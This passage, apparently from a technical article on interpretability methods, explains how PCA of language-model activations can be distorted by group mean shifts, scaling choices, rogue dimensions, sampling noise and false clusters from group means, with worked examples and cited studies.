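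Prompt formats are a common source of such groups. *StateSwap* (2026) pooled Qwen-2.5-7B's activations under two framings of multiple-choice questions and ran PCA separately at each layer. The framings overlapped in early layers, separated in middle layers and moved closer together again in later layers. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) found that prompts framed as documentation formed a comparatively isolated cluster in Phi-3.5-mini, and it advises caution in interpreting the geometry. These plots are good evidence that the mean activation depends on the framing, but much weaker evidence that the model represents the framing as a concept, because the prompts also differ in wording. Repeating the PCA after subtracting each framing's mean would show what structure remains within the framings.

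Text length can create groups too, if the analyst averages activations over each text. Suppose ordinary tokens have activations of length 1 and the first token has one of length 100. The first token then contributes a vector of length 5 to the average of a 20-token text, but only 0.5 to that of a 200-token text. In a dataset with equal numbers of these short and long texts, this difference adds about 4.5²/4 ≈ 5.1 of variance along the massive direction. The ordinary tokens' averages have length at most 1, so their total variance cannot exceed 1. PC1 would therefore separate short texts from long ones, regardless of topic.

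With more than two groups, the added term is Σ p_g(μ_g − μ)(μ_g − μ)ᵀ, where p_g is the share of group g and μ_g its mean. This term can span at most one fewer direction than there are groups, so pooling 30 layers can produce up to 29 components that only distinguish layers. In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) pooled activations from all layers and all steps of a model's written reasoning, normalized them across layers and steps, and then applied PCA. If the normalization used one mean and one scale for all layers, it did not remove the differences between layer means.

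In one model and data set, Chang and colleagues found that steps expressing uncertainty or checking earlier work lay apart from three other kinds of step. Differences between layers cannot explain this if every step contributes the same layers, but wording might. The researchers represented each step by its first token, and checking steps probably often begin with words such as "Wait". Comparing steps that begin with the same word would show whether the separation comes from the wording or the kind of step.

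### When a small fraction of the sample has shifted

A group can determine the direction of PC1 even if it supplies only 5% of the rows. Li, Li and Yao (2026), in *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean*, simulated 1,000 data points in 900 dimensions. The variance was 1 in every direction except one, where it was about 2.9. They then moved 5% of the points by about 8.7 units in a random direction. By the formula above, this adds 0.0475 × 8.7² ≈ 3.6 to the variance along the shift, raising it to 4.6, which is more than the 2.9 along the original leading direction.

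Ordinary centered PCA then returned a PC1 whose alignment with the PC1 of the clean data averaged 0.09, on a scale where 1 means the same line and 0 means a right angle. Centering could not correct this because it subtracts a single mean, and the sample contained two groups with different means. Several methods designed to resist outliers did little better, with averages between 0.08 and 0.14. Those methods typically assume that the contamination is sparse or has no preferred direction, but a shifted group is displaced in many coordinates at once, along a single line.

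The original components still appeared at other ranks. Li and colleagues proved that they remain almost unchanged when the dimension and sample size are both large, the shift has a random direction, and the shifted points have the same covariance as the rest. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given component, so the shift adds a new component and barely changes the others.

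One remedy is to add another shift, again in a random direction, and rerun PCA. The added shift combines with the existing one and changes its eigenvalue, while eigenvalues that come from the covariance change only by about as much as sampling noise would cause. Keeping the components with stable eigenvalues raised the average alignment to 0.96. In real activations, though, a change of prompt format might well move the mean partly along a direction in which the activations already vary. PCA would then mix the shift with that variation, and the theorem would not apply.

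### Contrast pairs

Sometimes the difference between two means is what the analyst wants to find. A contrast pair consists of two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same question followed by an honest or a dishonest answer. Researchers use such pairs to find steering vectors, which they add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Write the difference between the two activations in pair i as

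dᵢ = δ + eᵢ,

where δ is the average difference and the eᵢ sum to zero. Running ordinary PCA on these difference vectors subtracts their mean, which is δ. The shared difference disappears, and PC1 describes how the pairs deviate from it.

Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that in the extreme case where every pair differs by the same vector, that vector is a perfect steering vector, but PC1 is undefined because the differences have no variance.

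Reversing a random half of the difference vectors dᵢ keeps centering from removing their shared direction. The mean of the vectors falls to about zero, so centering subtracts almost nothing. The product dᵢdᵢᵀ stays the same when dᵢ changes sign, so PCA now works on nearly the same matrix that uncentered PCA would use on the original differences. That matrix is δδᵀ plus the covariance of the eᵢ, where δ is the mean of the original differences and eᵢ = dᵢ − δ. For example, suppose that two pairs differ by (10, 3) and two by (10, −3). Ordinary PCA returns (0, 1) with 100% of the variance. After the analyst reverses one pair of each kind, PC1 is the shared direction, (1, 0), with 92%.

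*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by a random sign before PCA. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) computes 4,000 differences between fast and slow reasoning, half in each direction. The software toolkit *EasySteer* (2025) can achieve the same result by centering each pair on its midpoint, which places its members at dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2 and makes the mean exactly zero. The toolkit's other option applies PCA directly to the differences, which loses δ if PCA centers them.

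The components depend on how inputs are paired as well as on the signs. By default, the PCA method in *Representation Engineering* (2023) pairs inputs at random, without labels, and scales each difference to a standard length. The difference between two independent draws from a distribution has twice the covariance of a single draw, so apart from the scaling, PCA on random pairs finds the same components as PCA on the pooled activations. Taking differences can cancel the subject matter that two inputs share, but only if the pairs are matched.

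Im and Li compared steering methods on seven behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Steering with the mean difference averaged 75% accuracy, against 53% for PC1 of the differences, and was more accurate on every behavior. They also proved that the mean difference minimizes the average squared distance between the steered activations and their targets. This result follows from the definition of a mean and doesn't guarantee the best behavior, so the experiments are stronger evidence for using the mean difference.

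The results were closer in *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested the mean difference and PC1 of the centered differences as baselines on three tasks in each of three models. The mean difference gave higher accuracy in five of the nine cases, PC1 did in three, and they tied in one. No gap exceeded seven percentage points.

One argument for removing δ is that this shared difference contains everything that consistently distinguishes the two members of a pair, including format and tone. He and colleagues center their differences partly for this reason, then use several leading components instead of one. On a task about when to call an external tool, eight components captured 80% of the squared length of δ in Gemma-3-4B, 62% in Qwen3-4B and 43% in Llama-3.2-3B. The discarded mean was modestly useful in the Llama model, where forcing δ into the subspace raised accuracy from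 65.6% to 66.8% and the share of necessary tool calls that the model kept from 94.0% to 97.5%.

### Three scales, three first components

Besides choosing a center, the analyst chooses how to scale the activations. Covariance PCA leaves the centered activations unscaled. Standardized PCA divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives all coordinates equal variance. Unit-length PCA divides each activation by its length before centering, which keeps only its direction.

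This example uses four activations with two coordinates each, A = (4, −3), B = (4, 3), C = (24, 7) and D = (12, 5). Their lengths are 5, 5, 25 and 13. For each method, the table gives the scores and the angle of PC1 from the first axis in that method's coordinates.

| Preparation | Angle of PC1 | Explained variance | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only | 21° | 94% | −8.7 | −6.5 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
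| Standardization | 45° | 89% | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Unit length, then centering | 87° | 98% | −0.77 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

With centering only, PC1 scores correlate almost perfectly with activation length (r = 0.995). A and B are next to each other because both are short. When the activations are scaled to unit length, A and B are at opposite ends because their directions differ the most. Standardization puts PC1 at 45 degrees, as it does for any two positively correlated coordinates. Each PC1 explains about 90% of the variance or more, so the percentages don't help in choosing between them.

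### Standardization depends on the axes

Rotating all the activations rotates the components of covariance PCA in the same way and leaves the eigenvalues and scores unchanged. Replacing X with XQ for a rotation matrix Q changes the covariance matrix C to QᵀCQ, whose eigenvectors are Qᵀv for each eigenvector v of C. Unit-length PCA has the same property because rotation preserves length.

Standardization makes the result of PCA depend on the choice of coordinate axes. In the earlier toy data, whose PC1 is (1, 1)/√2, both coordinates have the same variance, so standardized PCA gives the same 80% and 20% split of variance as covariance PCA. If we rotate the data by 45 degrees so that the axes lie along PC1 and PC2, the new coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 16/3 and 4/3. Standardization then sets both variances to 1, so the split becomes 50% and 50% and PC1 is no longer defined,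 even though the rotation preserved all distances and angles.

Standardizing therefore assumes that the individual coordinates matter. This is reasonable inside an MLP, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, but harder to justify in the residual stream, where the architecture has no preferred axes. Training might still make particular coordinates special, as the outlier dimensions suggest, but this has to be checked for each model.

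Whitening, the rescaling applied to the rotated toy data, divides the scores on each principal component by their standard deviation, so the variance becomes 1 in every direction. Running PCA again on the same data is pointless because all the eigenvalues are equal. Whitening is more useful for measuring the distance between two group means relative to the spread within the groups. But it magnifies directions with very little variance, where estimates from a limited sample are least reliable.

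### Whether normalization layers supply the right scale

One argument for unit-length PCA starts from the network itself. In many language models, each attention layer and MLP receives the residual stream through a normalization step called RMSNorm:

x → √d · g ⊙ x/‖x‖,

where d is the number of coordinates, g is a learned vector of gains and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the result doesn't depend on the length of x. Since the next layer cannot detect the length, the argument goes, the analyst should ignore it too.

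Scaling activations to unit length before PCA is correct for a single layer's input, because the layer reads a normalized copy, but length still affects later computation. The layer adds its output to the original activation, so the same output changes the direction of a longer activation less. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns an activation of length 5 by about 11 degrees and one of length 25 by about 2 degrees. PCA on unit-length activations hides this difference.

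The argument also doesn't support standardization. The gains g rescale individual coordinates, but they need not equal the inverse of each coordinate's standard deviation. The weight matrix that follows rescales the coordinates again, differently for each layer that reads the stream. Normalization also doesn't do the centering that PCA needs. LayerNorm, an older step, subtracts the average of each activation's own coordinates, which generally doesn't remove a vector shared by all tokens.

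An analyst who wants to know what a layer receives can record the activations after that layer's normalization step, including its gains. These activations already have the scale the network uses, so the analyst doesn't have to guess which general-purpose rescaling best approximates it.

### Rogue dimensions and all-but-the-top

The practice of routinely removing leading components predates most work on transformers. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) studied word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, which assign each word one fixed vector. The word vectors shared a large common vector, between about a sixth and a half as long as the average word vector. After centering, a word's scores on the first two components varied visibly with its frequency. Mu and Viswanath proposed subtracting the mean and then removing about d/100 leading components, where d is the number of dimensions,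 which gives three for 300-dimensional vectors.

The method was tested on seven data sets of word pairs to see whether pairs that people rate as similar also had similar vectors. It improved all seven scores for word2vec and six for GloVe, whose remaining score fell from 77.0 to 74.4. The method is useful when word frequency is a nuisance, but it removes the information an analyst needs to study frequency.

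Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five coordinates dominated the average cosine similarity between activations in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They measured this by splitting each similarity into one term per coordinate and averaging the terms over 500,000 pairs of tokens. The dominant coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, had means far from zero and disproportionately high variance. In one XLNet layer, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average similarity. Its mean in the final layer was 180, whereas the other coordinates had an average near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. After they removed that coordinate, the similarities of the remaining vectors explained less than 3% of the variation in the original similarities.

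The rogue dimensions affected the models' predictions far less than they affected similarity, and removing them in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the predictions. This seems to conflict with the severe damage that Delisle and Tan caused by removing PC1. The results probably differ because Timkey and van Schijndel intervened only in the last four layers, after most of the computation had finished, while Delisle and Tan intervened in the middle layers. The values in the rogue dimensions also depended strongly on whether a token was a period or came first in the text, which suggests an overlap with massive activations.

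Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the corrected similarities matched human judgments. Standardization worked best overall and helped everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean was enough in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance. Removing the seven leading components generally worked but failed in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. The researchers concluded that the final layers retain information about word meaning that the rogue dimensions obscure.

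This is evidence that standardization improves one measurement in four models, but it doesn't show that the principal components of standardized data are closer to what a network uses.

Later researchers agree more on the warning than on a remedy. He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, cite rogue dimensions as a cause of misleadingly high similarities. They rescale each similarity against the values for random pairs without changing the coordinates, and acknowledge that this does not directly address the rogue dimensions. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) uses a method closer to all-but-the-top. To isolate the effect of emotion, it centers the differences between activations and removes their leading components, on the assumption that these contain the subject matter of the text.

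Whether PC1 is a nuisance depends on the sample. In the three models studied in *Centered Ablation*, PC1 was nearly parallel to the direction the researchers wanted to use for steering, so removing it would have deleted their signal. An analyst needs to know what a component separates before discarding it.

### Checking PC1 against length

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) shows how to check for the effect of scale. Lee ran Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements that were coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and recorded the activation at the last token before the model answered. In layer 12, PC1 explained 92.2% of the variance, and its scores had a correlation of 0.99995 with the lengths of the activation vectors. When Lee divided each activation by its length and repeated the PCA, the first component explained only 26.1%.

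Every row came from the last position of a prompt, so this PC1 cannot come from mixing first tokens with later ones. The simplest explanation is that the activations pointed in similar directions and differed mainly in length. If they all had exactly the same direction u, so that xᵢ = sᵢu with positive lengths sᵢ, PC1 would be u and its scores would follow length perfectly.

The correlation alone would not have established this. Suppose that half of the activations are (0, 1) and half are (10, 1), because some feature adds 10 to the first coordinate. Their lengths are 1 and about 10, so PC1 correlates perfectly with length. But the feature also changes their direction, so PC1 remains after the activations are rescaled to unit length. The unit vectors are (0, 1) and about (0.995, 0.100), which are still far apart. The second step of Lee's check, the fall from 92.2% to 26.1%, distinguishes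 his data from this case.

The four kinds of statement did not form four clusters at any depth Lee plotted. Yet a linear classifier separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.69 in layer 12 and 0.79 in layer 18, where chance is 0.5. Lee tested it on groups of related statements held out of training. So the fact that length dominated PC1 did not mean that the layer lacked information about coherence.

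### Matching the preparation to the question

No preparation is correct for every purpose, but a specific question usually settles the choice.

| Question | Preparation |
|---|---|
| Where do the activations lie relative to zero? | Report the mean and its length |
| In which directions does this sample vary most? | Subtract the overall mean and leave the scale alone |
| What varies within a prompt format, layer or length class? | Subtract each group's own mean |
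| What do contrast pairs have in common? | Average the differences, or reverse half of them before PCA |
| How does the contrast vary from pair to pair? | Center the differences |
| How do activations differ apart from length? | Divide each by its length, then center |
| Which coordinates vary together, whatever their sizes? | Standardize, if the coordinates have meaning of their own |
| What varies in the input to a particular layer? | Record activations after its normalization step, then center |

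The order of the preprocessing steps can also matter, because extreme tokens inflate a coordinate's standard deviation. If 1% of tokens have a value of 1,000 and the ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 1, standardizing the whole sample reduces the ordinary tokens' standard deviation to about 0.01, and removing the extreme tokens afterward doesn't restore it. An analyst who intends to exclude those tokens should do so before computing any mean or standard deviation.

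## How sampling noise produces components and clusters

Even after an analyst removes extreme tokens and chooses a suitable mean and scale, PCA can return components that reflect only sampling noise. Activations have thousands of dimensions, while a table of concept means may have only a few hundred rows. PCA searches all those dimensions for the direction in which the sample varies most, and chance alone makes the sample vary more in some directions than in others. The theory is simplest when the rows are independent draws. Ordered rows, such as successive layers, produce smooth curves for a separate reason.

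### Why directionless noise has a first component

Suppose that activations have d = 4,096 coordinates, each an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance is then 1 along every direction, and with unlimited data all 4,096 eigenvalues of the covariance matrix would equal 1. But n = 400 samples span at most 400 directions, so at least 3,696 eigenvalues are zero. The others still sum to about 4,096, so they average about 10, ten times the true variance in any direction.

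The Gram matrix shows why these nonzero eigenvalues also differ from each other. The inner product of a point with itself is about 4,096. The inner product of two different points is a sum of 4,096 random terms with mean zero, so its typical size is √4,096 = 64. The Gram matrix is therefore roughly 4,096 times the identity matrix, plus a symmetric matrix of random entries of size 64. By Wigner's semicircle law, the eigenvalues of an n × n symmetric matrix whose random entries have standard deviation s range from about −2s√n to 2s√n, which here is −2,560 to 2,560. Adding 4,096 gives Gram matrix eigenvalues from about 1,536 to 6,656, and dividing by n gives covariance eigenvalues from about 3.8 to 16.6.

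The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the exact limits. Let σ² be the noise variance in each direction and c = d/n. As d and n grow in a fixed ratio, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval between

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √c)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √c)²,

with density

√((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πcσ²x).

When c is greater than 1, the remaining fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are zero. In the example, √c = 3.2 and the edges are 2.2² ≈ 4.8 and 4.2² ≈ 17.6, so the first component of pure noise appears to have nearly 18 times its true variance.

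The largest noise eigenvalue converges to the upper edge, λ₊, and its fluctuations shrink in proportion to n^(−2/3), according to results reviewed in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005). In the example, the fluctuations are only about 0.1. The same limit holds for many kinds of non-Gaussian noise.

*Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics* (Bookstein, 2019) reports a simulation in which the law works well for a small sample. With 60 cases and 600 unrelated variables, the nonzero eigenvalues ranged from 5.07 to 17.18, close to the predicted 4.68 and 17.32. Half of the correlations between pairs of variables were smaller than 0.09 in absolute value, so looking at individual variables would have given no hint of a dominant direction.

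More data narrows the range. For 5 million independent samples in 4,096 dimensions, the same number of samples as Delisle and Tan had tokens, the range would be 0.94 to 1.06. Sampling noise is therefore mainly a problem for small tables, and for large ones whose rows are far from independent.

### When PCA can detect a real direction

Now suppose that one direction has a population variance of ℓ and all the others still have a variance of 1. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance model. Baik and colleagues found that the real direction affects the largest sample eigenvalue only if

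ℓ > 1 + √c.

Below this threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays at the noise edge, as if the real direction did not exist. Above it, the eigenvalue separates from the rest and converges to

ℓ + cℓ/(ℓ − 1).

This change is called the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché transition. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved it for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions, and conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data. Baik and Silverstein then established the eigenvalue limits for real data and any ratio of dimensions to samples in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*.

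With 4,096 dimensions and 400 samples, the real direction must have a variance above 4.2 to stand out from the noise, even though noise alone produces an eigenvalue of 17.6. The threshold is lower than that eigenvalue because PCA can tilt its component from the real direction toward directions in which the same samples happen to have large noise, and the mixture has more variance in the sample than either part.

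The tilt also makes the estimated direction wrong. Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, showed that the first component does not converge to the true direction if the number of dimensions keeps pace with the number of samples. For the angle θ between the two, *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives a formula that amounts to

cos²θ = ((ℓ − 1)² − c) / ((ℓ − 1)² + c(ℓ − 1)),

or zero if ℓ is below the threshold. (The guide calls this quantity the cosine, but it is the squared cosine.) For ℓ = 11, the squared overlap is (100 − 10.24)/(100 + 102.4) ≈ 0.44, so PC1 is about 48 degrees from the direction it is supposed to estimate.

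The table gives the results for other sample sizes, with 4,096 dimensions and noise of variance 1.

| Samples | Upper noise edge | Variance needed for detection | Sample eigenvalue when ℓ = 11 | Squared overlap when ℓ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.8 | 7.4 | 56.1 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 17.6 | 4.2 | 22.3 | 0.44 |
| 4,096 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 12.1 | 0.90 |
| 40,960 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 11.1 | 0.99 |

With 100 samples, the real direction passes the detection threshold, but PC1 is still almost entirely noise, because identifying a direction takes much more data than detecting that one exists.

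The eigenvalue from 400 samples is also too high, at 22.3, about twice the true variance of 11. New activations would have a variance of only 0.44 × 11 + 0.56 × 1 ≈ 5.4 along the estimated PC1, so their scores would spread about half as widely as the original ones. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses Johnstone and Paul's names for the three distortions: eigenvalue spreading for the unequal noise eigenvalues, eigenvalue bias for the inflated variance, and eigenvector inconsistency for the wrong direction. It suggests that the last is the least widely recognized.

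The estimated component tilts away from the true direction by a predictable angle, but which way it tilts is random. *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (2013) describes the estimates as lying on a cone around the true direction. Two separate sets of 400 samples would therefore give first components about 64 degrees apart, even though both sets contain the same real direction.

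Papers define the strength of a real direction in different ways, which can cause errors. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) defines θ as the variance added on top of the noise, but gives its threshold as σ²(1 + √c), which is the threshold for the total variance. The added variance only needs to exceed σ²√c, which is 3.2 in the example instead of 4.2.

If the true direction involves only a few coordinates, selecting a small subset of the coordinates before running PCA, as Johnstone and Lu do, partly remedies the problem by removing most of the noise dimensions. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) discuss this idea for 500,000 gene expression levels, where a short list of genes is plausible and easy to interpret. The residual stream has no natural coordinates comparable to genes, so an analyst would need evidence that the direction of interest is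 concentrated in a few of the coordinates used.

### Why lower components are unstable

Sampling noise can also mix real directions with each other. Suppose two perpendicular directions have population variances of 1.1 and 1.0. In a sample of 400, their covariance typically has a magnitude of √(1.1 × 1.0/400) ≈ 0.05 rather than zero. A covariance of 0.05 rotates the components by 22.5 degrees. If the variances were 2 and 1, the same covariance would rotate them by less than 3 degrees.

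The Davis-Kahan bound describes this in general. Let C be the population covariance matrix and Ĉ the one computed from the sample. If v and v̂ are their k-th components, then

sin∠(v, v̂) ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / gap,

where ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest factor by which the error matrix stretches any vector, and the gap is the distance from the k-th population eigenvalue to its nearest neighbor. In the example with variances 1.1 and 1.0, an error of 0.05 and a gap of 0.1 make the right-hand side 1, so the bound permits any rotation at all. With a gap of 1 it limits the angle to 5.7 degrees. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual rotation can be much smaller.

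When two eigenvalues are exactly equal, the individual components have no definite direction even with unlimited data, as in the Ferris wheel example. The plane they span is still well defined if no other eigenvalue equals theirs (*Sparse PCA*, 2012). An analyst can therefore make claims about the plane of PC4 and PC5 that would be unjustified for PC4 alone.

Lower components are usually less stable because eigenvalues tend to crowd together further down the list. For two components of Gaussian data, the typical rotation caused by sampling is about

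√(λⱼλₖ) / (√n |λⱼ − λₖ|) radians,

as long as this is small. If the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k, the rotation between neighbors is approximately k/√n. With 10,000 independent samples, PC1 and PC2 would mix by about 1 degree and PC10 and PC11 by 6 degrees, while PC50 and PC51 would mix by more than 20 degrees.

Experiments on gene activity in single cells follow this pattern. *Benchmarking principal component analysis for large-scale single-cell RNA-sequencing* compared components from the full data with components from a random subset. Lower-ranked components matched less closely, and cells with extreme values sometimes influenced them.

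In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) report a set of nearly equal components in a small transformer with 16 attention heads. They analyzed susceptibilities rather than activations. A susceptibility measures how the model's error on one token and its overall error vary together when the weights of one head change. Their table had a column for each head and 260,000 rows, each for a token in its context. After standardization, PC1 explained 95.19% of the variance and PC2 explained 2.62%. The next four components explained 0.58%, 0.33%, 0.28% and 0.22%.

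The researchers concluded that there was no obvious reason to choose PC3 over the next three components as the third axis of a plot. But similar percentages of variance alone don't show that two components are interchangeable, because their stability also depends on the sample size. By the formula above, PC4 and PC5 would typically mix by about 17 degrees in a sample of 400, but by less than 1 degree with 260,000 independent Gaussian rows. The real rows are neither fully independent nor Gaussian, so the true angle is probably larger.

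### Valid signal in low-variance components

The same data show why an analyst shouldn't discard low-variance components automatically. Wang and colleagues used UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to keep neighboring points together, and found that spaces, newlines and similar tokens formed a fin sticking out from the main body of points. The fin was not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, which suggests that the information separating it was in PC4 or a later component. Tokens containing digits stood out only on PC5, which accounted for 0.28% of the variance.

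UMAP can create false clusters, so the plot alone would be weak evidence that the fin of spacing tokens is real. But the average susceptibilities of these tokens, which are measured without projection, also changed with the number of spaces before them. The fin appeared in all four models trained from different random starting points, and sampling noise would be unlikely to produce such agreement.

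A low-ranking component can be reliable because the Davis-Kahan bound depends on the gap between eigenvalues, not on their rank. Suppose three nuisance directions have variances of 50, 20 and 10, a meaningful direction has a variance of 3, and all other directions have a variance of 1. With enough samples, PC4 will recover the meaningful direction accurately because no other eigenvalue is close to 3. The first three components could also be stable, even though they are irrelevant to the question.

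### Clusters from averages of noise

Noise can produce clusters as well as directions when researchers run PCA on group means. Bookstein simulated 300 unrelated measurements on 30 specimens and split the specimens arbitrarily into three groups of ten. He computed the mean of each group, ran PCA on the three means, and plotted all 30 specimens on the two resulting axes. The groups formed three completely separate clusters at the corners of a nearly equilateral triangle. Twelve new simulations gave the same pattern.

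The separation follows from the number of dimensions. The mean of m samples has a noise variance of 1/m in each of the d coordinates, so two group means differ by a vector with squared length of about

2d/m.

With d = 300 and m = 10, the expected squared distance between two group means is 60, so the means are about 7.7 apart. Specimens within a group have a standard deviation of about 1 along the line between the means, so the groups look nearly eight standard deviations apart. The three means are about equally far from each other, so they form a roughly equilateral triangle.

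Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, explain that PCA of the group means keeps all the variation between the means but only a small part of the variation within groups. In the full 300-dimensional space, two specimens are about √600 ≈ 24.5 apart whether or not they belong to the same group. Cardini and colleagues therefore recommend testing for group differences in the full space.

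Tables of concept vectors carry the same risk. If an experimenter averages 20 prompts for each of three concepts in 4,096 dimensions, pure noise would separate the concepts by √(2 × 4,096/20) ≈ 20 standard deviations. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which reduces the effect. If C is the covariance within each group, the squared distance between two means is about 2 tr(C)/m, where tr(C) is the sum of its eigenvalues. The variance within a group along a typical chance difference is tr(C²)/tr(C). Dividing the squared distance by this variance and taking the square root gives a false separation of about

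√(2 × participation ratio/m)

standard deviations. If the participation ratio is 100, 20 prompts per concept still produce a false separation of about 3.2 standard deviations, enough for fairly distinct clusters.

Cardini and colleagues also found in simulations that correlation between variables weakens false separation between groups but doesn't remove it. They generated groups with identical true means, using covariances from marmot jaws and monkey skulls. False separation was weaker in the jaw data, where 10 components explained 90% of the variance, than in the skull data, where 56 were needed to explain as much. In both datasets, false separation increased with the number of variables.

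Lu and colleagues' role vectors are much less vulnerable to sampling noise because each averages up to 1,200 responses. With a participation ratio of 100, noise would separate two roles by only about 0.4 standard deviations. The role table also needed only 4 to 19 components to explain 70% of its variance, whereas about 400 vectors of directionless noise in 4,096 dimensions would need more than 200. Accidents of wording in the instructions might still add noise, because they average out over only the five instructions used for each role, not over 1,200 responses.

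Unequal group sizes also distort PCA of group means. In 4,096 dimensions with noise of variance 1 in each, the mean of 100 activations lies about 6 units from the true mean, while the mean of 5 activations lies about 29 units from it. PCA gives each group's mean the same weight, so the smallest groups tend to define the ends of the leading axes. Bookstein warns about this in studies of fossils, where some species have very few specimens. In a language model, a rare concept with few examples could appear extreme for the same reason.

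Noise can also make a straight pattern look curved. Bookstein simulated four groups of ten specimens, spaced equally along one real factor and measured on 400 variables. The first axis from PCA of the group means recovered the real factor, but the next two came from noise, and the means traced what looked like a cubic curve. A graded series of concepts, such as four sizes of object, could likewise appear curved in an activation plot even if the model represents it along a straight line.

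Recomputing the axes after leaving out one specimen at a time did not expose the false clusters, because the triangle hardly changed. Permutation tests can also mislead, depending on what they compare. Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, examine a more direct remedy, plotting each specimen on axes computed without it. If the groups are pure noise, a specimen left out of its group's mean should not tend to lie near that mean. For concept vectors, an analyst could compute the axes from half of the prompts and plot the other half.

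### Is everything above the noise edge signal?

Some researchers use the Marchenko-Pastur edge to separate signal from noise in activations. Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, treats eigenvalues above the edge as carrying "causal information" and compresses networks by keeping the corresponding directions. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* calls the range below it a calibrated reference for noise-like activations. But an eigenvalue above the edge rules out only the possibility that the rows are independent draws with equal variance in every direction. Activations violate both conditions even when they have no interesting structure.

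Tokens from the same document are not independent. Suppose a sample has 80 documents of 512 tokens each, or 40,960 tokens, and every activation is noise with a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions. One tenth of that variance comes from a random offset that all tokens in a document share. If the tokens were independent, the upper edge of the eigenvalue spectrum would be 1.73. But the 80 document offsets produce about 80 eigenvalues between roughly 5 and 8. An analyst who treated every eigenvalue above that edge as a signal would count about 80 signals, and a new set of documents would give about 80 different ones.

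The number of independent rows that would give the same precision is the effective sample size. For groups of L rows with correlation ρ within each group, a standard formula is

n_eff = n / (1 + (L − 1)ρ).

Here the formula gives 40,960/52.1 ≈ 786 samples. Using 786 instead of 40,960 raises the edge to 10.8, and none of the false signals exceed it. The formula applies to the precision of a mean, so it is only a rough guide for eigenvalues. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) has the same limitation. It derives a noise level proportional to 1/√P for correlations estimated from P pairs of tokens, assuming the pairs are independent.

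Effective sample size probably falls with depth, given Cagnetta and Acevedo's finding about deeper layers. The number of eigenvalues above a fixed edge could then rise with depth even if the network represented no additional structure.

Real activations also lack a uniform noise level. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) states that the eigenvalues of language models' activation correlations follow a power law, and attributes this to similar patterns in natural language, such as word frequencies. Because a power law has a heavy tail, the eigenvalues decline gradually, with no clear boundary between a few large ones and a flat background.

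The analyst must then estimate a single σ² even though the data don't have one, and the number of components above the upper edge can depend heavily on the method. Suppose that the k-th of 4,096 population eigenvalues is 1/k, and that there are 409,600 independent samples, so sampling noise is slight. The upper edge is 1.21σ². About 380 components lie above it if σ² is set to the average eigenvalue, and about 1,700 if σ² is set to the median.

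*Asymptotic properties of Principal Component Analysis and shrinkage-bias adjustment* (2016) notes that most theory of high-dimensional PCA assumes the population eigenvalues are all equal except for a few large ones. It extends the theory to cases where the remaining eigenvalues differ, as does *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (2008). Both extensions still assume that a few real directions stand out from a background, but eigenvalues that follow a smooth power law have no such separation.

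An experiment on weights shows that components below the edge can affect a model's accuracy. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) applied the Marchenko-Pastur edge to the weight matrices of attention layers. In Mistral-7B, removing every component above the edge lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 62.7% to 26.9%, where guessing gives 25%. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing 186,273 components below the edge lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 32.9%. In LLaMA-3-8B, removing 7,013 components below the edge from the matrices that determine what attention copies between tokens lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 25.4%.

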